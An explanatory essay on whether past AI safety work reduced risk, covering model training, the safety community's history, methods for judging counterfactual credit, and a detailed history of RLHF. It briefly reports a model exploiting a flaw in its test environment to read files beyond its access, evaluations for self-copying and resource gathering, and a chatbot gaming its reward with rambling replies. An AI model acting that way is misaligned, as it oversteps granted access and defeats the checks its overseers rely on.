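# Which Past AI Safety Work Made a Difference

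## What has AI safety work produced, and who produced it?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. One part of it, roughly 25 years old, deals with severe harm from advanced AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or a system that its makers can no longer control. People in this part of the field have published research, tested models, advised governments and recruited newcomers, and AI developers and governments have adopted much of what they proposed. Informed people disagree about whether those things would have happened anyway and whether they lowered the risk.

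### How developers make and release a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. It runs on a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. A training program, not a person, sets these strengths, called weights. It runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce errors until the network does the task well. The engineers then have a system that works, but they mostly cannot explain how it works inside, and a lot of safety research starts from that problem.

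The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into six stages. Developers first gather and clean their data, much of it from the internet, and filter out some harmful material. In pretraining, the model then learns from billions or trillions of examples, mostly by predicting the next fragment of a text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model holds a lot of information but makes a poor assistant. It may answer a question with more questions, because questions in text often come in lists.

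Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer and assign the reward automatically. Helpfulness and caution can't be checked this way, so developers turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model until it produces outputs that the second model scores highly. They alternate this training with tests, add a chat window, filters and other tools, release the system, and keep monitoring and updating it.

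Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company trained and tested two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic pretrained the model on web pages, other datasets and text from other models, then post-trained it, aiming for an assistant that behaves according to a written "constitution". It then ran dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do or help with something severely harmful. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

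Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, separately tested how far the model could automate AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's view that this risk was low. One outside partner caught the model exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have had access to. Anthropic then released the model to everyone as Fable, with blocks on risky biology and cybersecurity tasks, and to vetted users as Mythos, with looser blocks. It kept this arrangement for their successors (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

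Safety work can enter at nearly every one of these points. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey from the AI policy research institute GovAI, covers five of them: filtering the pretraining data, post-training, monitoring use, controlling who gets access, and testing before release. Developers have recently begun to worry about the period before release as well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, starts with containing models in sealed-off computing environments during research.

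Interpretability and government regulation fit less neatly into the sequence. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, and in principle it can be used at any stage once there is a network to examine. In 2026, Anthropic analysed a model's internals to check how far it could trust its own alignment tests. Governments have the most leverage over pretraining because it needs so many chips. Bengio and colleagues point out that rules on access to computing power therefore affect it more than the other stages.

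### Who makes up the AI safety community

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations whose stated aim is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. People disagree about who belongs to it, for reasons that are fairly clear from its history.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest AI safety organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, gives its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". According to MIRI, Yudkowsky had realised by 2003 that getting such a system to share human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem, now known as alignment. Yudkowsky's blog posts gave rise to LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers still publish.

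The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine far more capable than people could be very hard to control. It appeared just as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were publicly voicing similar fears, and the subject began to reach people who had never heard of LessWrong.

According to the wiki *Timeline of AI safety*, the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made AI safety a focus area in 2016. A year later it gave $30 million to OpenAI, which went on to build ChatGPT. That was eight times the $3.75 million it gave to MIRI, which had started the field. In 2019 it put $55 million into a new think tank in Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

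By then much of the technical work had moved into companies. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, had let some of its staff study alignment and interpretability. OpenAI, founded in 2015, had a safety team early on, and in 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. (How far fear of AI helped to create these companies is a large question in itself.) Also in 2021, Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. Other non-profits outside the companies include Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

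Governments were the last to take up AI safety work. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the United Kingdom set up a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States created its own institute. AISI has three years of experience testing frontier models but does not regulate anyone. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

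### Why the boundary matters for credit

If AI safety work is defined by its stated aims, it includes the work of many people paid by the companies being judged. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how closely the field's organisations are connected. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, and it has also hired from the field's funding and recruiting organisations. Christiano worked at OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center before becoming head of safety at the American government's AI safety institute. Transformer is connected too, since Coefficient Giving is the main funder of both the outlet and many of the groups it covers.

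None of this shows bad faith, and Transformer's own sources mostly thought that people handled the conflicts honestly. But it does make it hard to decide what to attribute to the community. If Anthropic's safety staff count as members, the community can claim credit for Anthropic's safety policies, but it is also partly responsible for the increasingly powerful models that Anthropic builds and sells. Anyone who leaves those staff out should leave out both the policies and the models. A sympathetic writer can easily make the mistake of attributing the policies to the community and the models to the company, and a hostile writer can just as easily do the reverse.

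The overlap also affects the evidence. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed research before publication, and that most of their comments concerned how it would look. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but if they are close to typical, company publications are a skewed sample of what safety teams found.

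### The contributions in question

Seven kinds of work often come up when people argue about the community's record. The table gives one landmark for each. Some landmarks had forerunners, and including a landmark does not settle who deserves the credit for it.

| Date | Landmark | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Field-building |
| June 2017 | Paul Christiano and co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind train game-playing programs and simulated robots on human comparisons | RLHF |
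| March 2020 | Chris Olah's team at OpenAI publishes *Zoom In*, which traces small "circuits" inside an image-recognition network | Interpretability |
| October 2022 | The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Chip export controls |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 after Beth Barnes's team at the Alignment Research Center has tested early versions for the ability to copy themselves and gather resources | Dangerous capability evaluations |
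| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Safety frameworks |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order requires developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Compute thresholds |

Field-building draws people, money and attention to a subject through books, conferences, grants and training programmes. Its results are the hardest to trace because they consist largely of what other people went on to do.

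A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which test results require which safeguards or a halt. OpenAI adopted its first version on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of some dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the promise also covers development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership may reject the recommendation.

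A compute threshold is a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets one at 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

The export controls differ from the other items in the table because American officials justified them by citing national security and China's military, and many people with no interest in AI safety wanted them. They belong here because researchers at CSET had studied how the United States might restrict the supply of chips, and some CSET staff later worked in the Biden administration.

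### Why people ask whether it worked

Researchers and funders use past results to decide what to work on and fund next. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups concerned with "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Senior researchers disagree about which subjects these newcomers should choose. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the rush into one popular branch of interpretability "misguided" and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

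Uptake is the easiest thing to measure. It means that developers or governments have adopted an idea or method, whatever its effect on risk. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. That is substantial uptake, since such documents barely existed three years earlier. But companies had several reasons to publish them. OpenAI and others had pledged to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024, as OpenAI reported at the time, and some governments were starting to write such practices into law.

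Credit for an outcome depends on what would have happened if nobody had done the work. Often the same thing would probably have happened later, so the work's contribution is the time it saved. Other outcomes had several sufficient causes, so removing one would not have prevented them. Anthropic's use of outside testers in 2026 may be an example. Many of its staff believe in outside testing, and the company also arranges it under the framework it uses to comply with Californian and European rules.

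Even a contribution that nobody else would have made could have done harm, so its net effect is the good it did for safety minus the harm. Critics worry most about acceleration, which means making powerful AI arrive sooner or drawing more money and competitors into building it. The harshest critics think AI safety work as a whole made matters worse. They argue that warnings about superhuman machines attracted founders and investors to AI, and that techniques such as RLHF made the models pleasant enough to sell. Transformer makes a narrower accusation of "safety-washing" against the companies, whose leaders speak of catastrophe and then cite the danger as a reason to build quickly, before someone less careful does.

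MIRI writes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", and it now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. It is hard to dispute that the field has fallen short of its founders' goal, since companies are building ever stronger models and alignment methods remain imperfect. But this does not show whether the danger would be greater or smaller today if Yudkowsky had never started the institute, and MIRI does not estimate that in its account of its history.

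## How can anyone tell afterwards what a contribution changed?

Any claim about what AI safety work changed compares real events with a counterfactual, an imagined history without that work. Nobody can rerun the past 25 years without MIRI, or without a particular paper or grant, to check the comparison. People who study research funding have the same problem. A June 2026 research agenda from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, still lists how to construct credible counterfactuals among its foundational questions. However, some ways of guessing are better than others.

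### From the work to the risk

Safety work lowers a risk only if somebody adopts it, the adopters do something they would not otherwise have done, and that change in behaviour makes severe harm less likely.

Suppose a safety group designs a test of whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and a company adopts it, running it before every release. The test changes the managers' behaviour only if its results affect when they release a model or what safeguards they use, for example if a bad result leads them to add a filter. The filter lowers the risk only if it stops people who could not get the same help from another company's model. It might even raise the risk if managers trust it enough to release a model they would otherwise have kept inside the company.

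Adoption is easier to establish than a change in behaviour, and a reduction in risk is the hardest to establish. Companies announce what they adopt, but outsiders don't see most of the decisions that would reveal a change in behaviour. The worst outcomes have not happened, so nobody can count how many a given safeguard prevented.

### Never, later or in another form

Without a particular contribution, the same thing might never have come about, it might have come about later, or something else might have done part of the same job. A government with no compute threshold, for instance, might have used revenue to decide which companies to regulate. People arguing about credit often assume, without saying so, that the contribution would never have been made otherwise. If many people are close to a technical idea, though, it is usually safer to guess that someone would have reached it later.

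If someone else would have done the same work later, the contribution is a speed-up, and its value is the delay avoided multiplied by the benefit per unit of time. In an example with invented numbers, one group publishes the pathogen test 18 months before another would have published an equally good one. While companies use the test, it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points a year, so the first group has lowered that chance by 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 percentage points. Someone who assumed that nobody else would have built the test within ten years would credit the group with 2 percentage points, nearly seven times as much.

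In practice nobody knows the delay, so it makes sense to average over the possibilities. Say there is an 80% chance that the delay would have been 18 months and a 20% chance of ten years. The expected delay is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.2 years, and the credit rises to 0.64 percentage points. More than 60% of that credit comes from the 20% chance of a ten-year delay. A lot of disagreement about past work is probably about a small probability like this one, which is very hard to estimate.

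The same calculation works for harm, and people have used it to estimate by how many weeks ChatGPT sped up AI development. But it leaves out the work that the group that would have built the test in 2024 can now do instead, which is also part of the first group's contribution.

The calculation fails when the benefit per year is not constant. If no model could help with pathogens before 2025, both versions of the test would have arrived in time, and the 18-month lead made very little difference, but the same lead starting in 2025 could matter a great deal.

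Measuring a contribution by how much sooner it made something happen is especially misleading when an early choice fixes later ones. For example, the first law on frontier models might sort them by the computation used in training. Companies would then build their compliance work around that number, and other countries would copy the wording. If someone proposed sorting models by what they can do a year later, the switch would cost too much. The first proposal came only a year before the second, but its effect is the whole difference between the two kinds of law for as long as the law lasts. That effect is negative if the later proposal was better. Lock-in is easy to allege, and a convincing case needs evidence that people tried to change the early choice and could not.

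### Outcomes with several sufficient causes

An outcome with several sufficient causes is overdetermined. If two neighbours phone the fire brigade about a burning house, neither call makes a difference on its own, although the house would have burned down if neither had phoned. The adoption of company safety frameworks may be a similar case, since a summit pledge, new laws and the example of competitors all encouraged it.

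How much a contribution changed depends on whether we imagine the past without one researcher or without the whole AI safety community. A researcher may be replaceable because a colleague had the same idea, but both may have had it because the same small community trained and funded them. If someone else in that community would have done the work, that is a good argument against crediting the individual, but not against crediting the community.

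The best-known evidence that someone else would usually have made the same contribution comes from the history of science. Clancy recalls in *How common is independent discovery?* that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone almost simultaneously, and that inventors in three countries claimed the lightbulb. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 such cases. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) drew the usual inference that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. Merton had gone further in 1961, in a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, proposing that all discoveries are in principle multiple and that those made only once are the ones that need explaining.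 Many of Henry Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other people rediscovered them.

A list of 150 simultaneous discoveries cannot show how common they are, because nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries that only one person was close to making. Historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many others tried and failed, so they cannot say how many people it takes to make a solution likely. Merton, who was more careful than many who cite the idea, warned that if a funder saves money by backing a single team, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Very few people worked on alignment in 2005, whereas thousands of engineers were trying to improve language models by 2023, so early work on neglected questions was probably harder to replace than later work on popular ones.

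Merton also argued that repeated discoveries are useful. Scientists often overlook a finding until someone makes it again, and the repetition raises the chance that they will absorb it. Whoever publishes second may therefore deserve much of the credit for its uptake.

### What a document or a witness is worth

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to find out whether a particular piece of work led to a particular decision. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence selected and analysed in light of stated hypotheses. In practice, the investigator writes down the rival explanations, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for it.

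Collier sorts the evidence into four tests, two of which come up constantly. Failing a hoop test eliminates a hypothesis, but passing one doesn't confirm it. For example, if a safety group's memo shaped a government rule, officials must have had the memo before they settled the text. A later date on the memo rules out the hypothesis, but an earlier date proves little because officials receive a lot of memos. Passing a smoking-gun test confirms a hypothesis, while failing one weakens it only somewhat. The memo hypothesis would pass if an official draft reproduced the memo's odd phrasing, including a typing error. Collier's other two tests are the "straw in the wind" test, which makes a hypothesis slightly more or less likely, and the "doubly decisive" test, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods, notes that evaluators rarely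 have doubly decisive evidence.

In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommended two refinements. The first is Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations can both be true. For example, officials might have wanted a rule for their own reasons and still have taken its content from the memo. The second is to replace the pass-or-fail tests with probabilities, using Bayes's rule. Evidence then changes confidence in a hypothesis according to how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

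In another invented example, an investigator starts out 30% confident that officials took their rule from the memo, and then learns one of the following.

| What the investigator learns | Chance of this if officials used the memo | Chance of this if they did not | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early draft copies the memo's wording | 40% | 4% | 81% |
| The memo's author says it was decisive | 90% | 60% | 39% |
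| A full search of the drafts turns up no copied wording | 60% | 96% | 21% |

The copied wording is ten times more likely if officials used the memo, so the odds that they used it rise from 30:70 to 300:70, a probability of 81%. The author's word is much weaker evidence, because authors tend to claim influence whether or not they had it. A rival who grudgingly credited the memo would be much more credible. Five colleagues who repeat the author's story add almost nothing if they all heard it from the author. A failed search counts against the story only if the investigator could see the drafts.

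Even a strong result leaves most of the question open. According to IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, process tracing can show how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention. Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* likewise presents it as a way to become more confident that there was an impact, not to measure that impact. The investigator in the example may be 81% sure that officials used the memo without knowing whether they would have written much the same rule a month later if they hadn't had it.

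### Two attempts to trace technology back to research

In the 1960s, two parts of the American government tried to work out where successful technologies had come from and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

The Defense Department wanted to know whether its research spending paid off. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including the Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft and several torpedoes and mines. They looked for technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had lacked, and traced it back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. They went back no further than the Second World War. Each team had about three months. Together they documented 710 events, and the project's director estimated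 that a more thorough search might have found two to three times as many.

The teams found that 95% of the useful knowledge came from work the department had supported, directly or indirectly. Over the period, the department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology, and industry and other federal agencies about $6 billion, so one might have expected the department's share to be around 60%. The teams also found that 61% of the events had aimed at a specific military requirement. Very few came from recent research with no application in view.

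The early Hindsight results were awkward for the National Science Foundation, which funds this kind of research. Its *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) responded by examining five innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of studying molecules by trapping them in frozen gas). TRACES set no starting date and traced ferrites back to crystal chemistry in 1895. About 70% of the events it found were "nonmission" research, meaning work done for the sake of knowledge. It concluded that such research lay at the origin of all five innovations.

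Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. In the TRACES data, 70% of the nonmission events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the events in research directed at an application. Discarding everything older than 20 years would therefore cut the nonmission share of events from 70% to about half, on a rough calculation. There is a hint of the same pattern in Project Hindsight, where directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 or more.

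The time span cannot be the whole explanation, because half is still far more than "very few". Hindsight covered upgrades to military equipment, while TRACES covered new civilian inventions, and the two studies classified research differently. Each study also reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor's budget.

Hindsight's planners also hoped to calculate the value of research per dollar, but failed. More than 80% of the events had been used in more than one weapon system, and the improvements came from many advances working together. This is the reverse of overdetermination. If a missile needs all of ten advances, the whole gain is lost without any one of them, so each of the ten teams can claim credit for all of it.

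Accounts of AI have the same problem with starting dates. A history of RLHF that begins with ChatGPT in 2022 will feature product engineers, and one that begins with the 2017 experiments will feature safety researchers. If it begins decades earlier, most of the people in it will be academics who were not thinking about catastrophe. All of these histories could be accurate, but none shows what would have happened without the people in it.

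### Who supplies the evidence

Most people who know what happened in AI safety took part in it, and their reputations and funding depend partly on how much their work is thought to have mattered. Merton found that scientists are poor witnesses about their own importance. His rule of thumb was that when a biographer says a scientist cared little about being first, the book will probably describe a dispute over priority a few pages later. One biographer called the surgeon William Halsted "indifferent to matters of priority", but about twenty pages later included a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years. Confessions call for the same caution, because a researcher who regrets having helped to start the AI race is also claiming to have mattered.

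Secrecy inside companies makes some contributions look more important than they were and hides others. If three companies had developed a technique and only one published it, that company looks much harder to replace than it was. An employee who talked managers out of a dangerous release may be unable to tell anyone. Outsiders struggle to learn such facts, and insiders have a stake in them. The department behind Project Hindsight also had to choose between outside and inside evaluators. It expected laboratories to guard their commercial secrets from outside contractors, so it relied mainly on its own staff, who found that the department's money had paid for nearly everything useful.

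Another problem is that evaluations often study only successes. Project Hindsight deliberately covered research whose results were "known unequivocally to have been utilized", so it cannot show how often research fails, or whether the things successful projects had in common, such as close contact with engineers, were missing from the failures. NCSES, the American government's statistical agency for science and engineering, notes that case studies of commercially successful products are common and that failures get less coverage. Studies of early action on other risks can have the same bias. In AI safety, people still argue about RLHF and export controls because developers and governments adopted them. Hardly anyone writes the history of an alignment proposal that nobody used, though such proposals also took money and years of work.

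### Four questions to ask of any case

1. What did people do, and when? The answer should name particular work, with dates, because "raising awareness" is too vague to compare with anything.
2. Who else was close to doing it? Rival projects, earlier publications and other people's motives all help to show whether the alternative was never, later or another form.
3. What did developers or governments adopt, and what did they then do differently?
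4. What did that do to the risk, counting any acceleration as well as any protection?

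## Would companies have trained models on human feedback without safety researchers?

Without safety researchers, companies would probably still have trained language models on human feedback, but later, perhaps by about a year. The evidence is better here than for most of the safety community's work, because nearly everyone involved published papers with dates and author lists. Researchers worried about advanced AI built the version of RLHF that companies adopted. Academics with other aims had most of its parts by 2019, but nobody outside a small circle of safety researchers and their colleagues seems to have combined them in a commercial language model before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

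### How people's choices become a training signal

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, into InstructGPT, which was much better at doing what users asked. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors also ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, so OpenAI could collect many comparisons at low cost.

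The researchers then fitted RLHF's second model, called the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r. They assumed that the numbers predict people's choices according to a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the difference between the two scores matters, as in chess ratings. If A and B score the same, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives A 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimise −ln P, where P is the chance the formula gave to the choice the contractor made. When A leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B, and the larger loss moves the weights further. The data are noisy, since InstructGPT's contractors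 agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

In the last step, the language model answered new prompts and OpenAI trained it towards higher scores with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that its co-founder John Schulman and colleagues had published in 2017. But the score is only a guess at what people would prefer, and a model under enough pressure will find text that scores well and reads badly. So the researchers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

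total reward = r(answer) − β × ln(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

Here p_start is the probability the model gave the answer before this step, p_new is the probability it gives now, and β sets the size of the penalty for drift. If training has made an answer 20 times more likely, a β of 0.1 lowers its score by 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points.

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), a chatbot trained without the penalty learned to ask a question in every reply and then ramble to the maximum length, with phrases like "where did you say to me?"

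### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Computer scientists were training programs on human judgements well before the safety community took an interest. In 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented TAMER, in which a program learns to predict a human trainer's approval. In the early 2010s, Riad Akrour, Johannes Fürnkranz and others developed preference-based reinforcement learning, which uses comparisons instead of scores. These programs mostly handled small problems, often with features researchers had designed by hand.

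In June 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, applied the idea to large neural networks. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. They wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's and that their contribution was scaling it up. They also gave a safety motive, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the worry that AI systems would pursue goals that differ from ours.

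*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) describes the motive in more detail. Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and saw it as groundwork for more ambitious methods, in which AI systems would help people judge other AI systems. At the time, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical. An attempt to apply the method to language in mid-2017 looked too weak to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, was more convinced that language models were the right thing to work on, and started a larger team in 2018.

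That team published its first results in September 2019, in Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to continue stories in a given style. People preferred the text of a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the untuned model's 86% of the time. The results were worse for summarising, where a model trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences, perhaps because some contractors used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

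A year later Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed much of this by training the contractors more carefully and collecting 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The researchers wrote that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI were part of their motivation.

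OpenAI's alignment team built InstructGPT, which applied training on human feedback to almost anything a customer might type. In its best-known result, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. ChatGPT, built by a reinforcement learning team, followed within the year. Manke, writing for the University of California, reports that Schulman led that team.

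Two other companies, DeepMind and Anthropic, worked on RLHF in parallel. DeepMind researchers under Jan Leike set out a programme for learning rewards from people in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), and in September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic published its own RLHF assistant in April 2022. Neither company developed the method independently. Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind had co-written the 2017 paper, and Irving had moved to DeepMind by the time of Sparrow. Anthropic's founders included Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had co-written both the 2017 and 2019 papers.

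### What became of the method by 2026

Human comparisons are slow and costly, so developers have replaced many of them with AI feedback, in which one model judges another's answers. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) includes a typical prompt, in which the judging model reads a conversation and two possible replies, then picks the reply that better fits a stated principle, regardless of other merits. The rest of the training procedure can stay the same as with human feedback.

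Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does away with the separate reward model. For any reward and any β, there is a formula for the ideal end result of training: multiply the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging it gives

r(answer) = β × ln(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer)) + a constant for that prompt

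The constant cancels when both answers reply to the same prompt. Developers can therefore put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on people's choices, without reinforcement learning. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes two related methods, IPO, which does not assume an underlying reward model, and KTO, which needs only a judgment of whether each individual answer is desirable.

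For mathematics and programming, developers often train models with rewards for answers that pass an automatic check, instead of rewards based on human preferences. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) owed much of their skill to this method. RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2022 is now one of several training methods in use.

### Who else was close?

The best evidence that training on human feedback could have developed independently of safety researchers appeared in the same month as OpenAI's first language results. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues at universities in Germany and Israel took human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, fitted a reward model with the same pairwise formula, and used reinforcement learning to train summarising programs against it. Readers rated one program's summaries 2.20 out of 3, compared with 1.75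 when it was trained on the usual automatic score, which counts words shared with a reference summary. The paper cites earlier research on translation and summarising, but not Christiano's 2017 work. Its stated motive is that automatic scores are bad at telling good summaries from mediocre ones, and it suggests trying the idea on dialogue.

The researchers may have known about the 2017 paper even though they didn't cite it, but their approach looks like a natural one for people who just wanted better summaries. By then, other groups already had other parts of the method.

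| Work | Source of the reward | Reward model fitted to human judgements | Penalty for drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | Choices between clips of games and simulated robots | Yes | No |
| Jaques and colleagues, July 2019 | Mostly users' reactions in chats, such as positive sentiment | No | Yes |
| Böhm and colleagues, September 2019 | Ratings of news summaries | Yes | No |
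| Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | Choices between passages of text | Yes | Yes |

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that they took the drift penalty from Jaques's work. So the idea was in the air in 2019, in Merton's sense that enough people had the knowledge and tools to find it.

But researchers who had the idea were still far from building a product with it. Böhm and colleagues used reinforcement learning only to choose sentences from an article, not to write new ones. They also didn't adjust the network that read the text, partly because that would have taken too much computing power. Jaques and colleagues knew the 2017 paper and cited it as an example of what not to do. They wrote that asking people to press buttons "does not scale", and users of their own chatbot voted too rarely for the votes to be useful. If capable outsiders had read about the method and still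 thought it a dead end, somebody had to be unusually motivated to pay for tens of thousands of comparisons.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the strongest case for this view in a reply to Christiano's essay. He pointed out that no laboratory focused on making models more powerful had set up its own RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT. Anthropic had one, but he set it aside because many of the same people had built it. He argued that if the method had been so obviously useful, someone else should have been working on it. Habryka put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which makes his argument stronger.

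The author lists mostly support Habryka's claim. DeepMind, which had Sparrow, is a partial exception, but Irving helped write the Sparrow paper too. Still, only a handful of companies were training models of this size in 2022, so the absence of a project independent of safety researchers is weaker evidence than it seems.

Google, one of those companies, also came close to training a chatbot by reinforcement learning on human ratings. TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a summary of an interview with Schulman, lists Google's chatbots Meena and LaMDA as parallel work, aimed more at entertainment than at useful tasks. Google had people rate LaMDA's replies, trained the model to predict the ratings, and used the predictions to choose among candidate replies, so it had most of a reward model. As far as its published description of January 2022 shows, Google did not train LaMDA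 against those predictions by reinforcement learning.

Christiano told Habryka that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later" and that companies would have done it once it mattered commercially. His main example was Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought Schulman would have built RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety.

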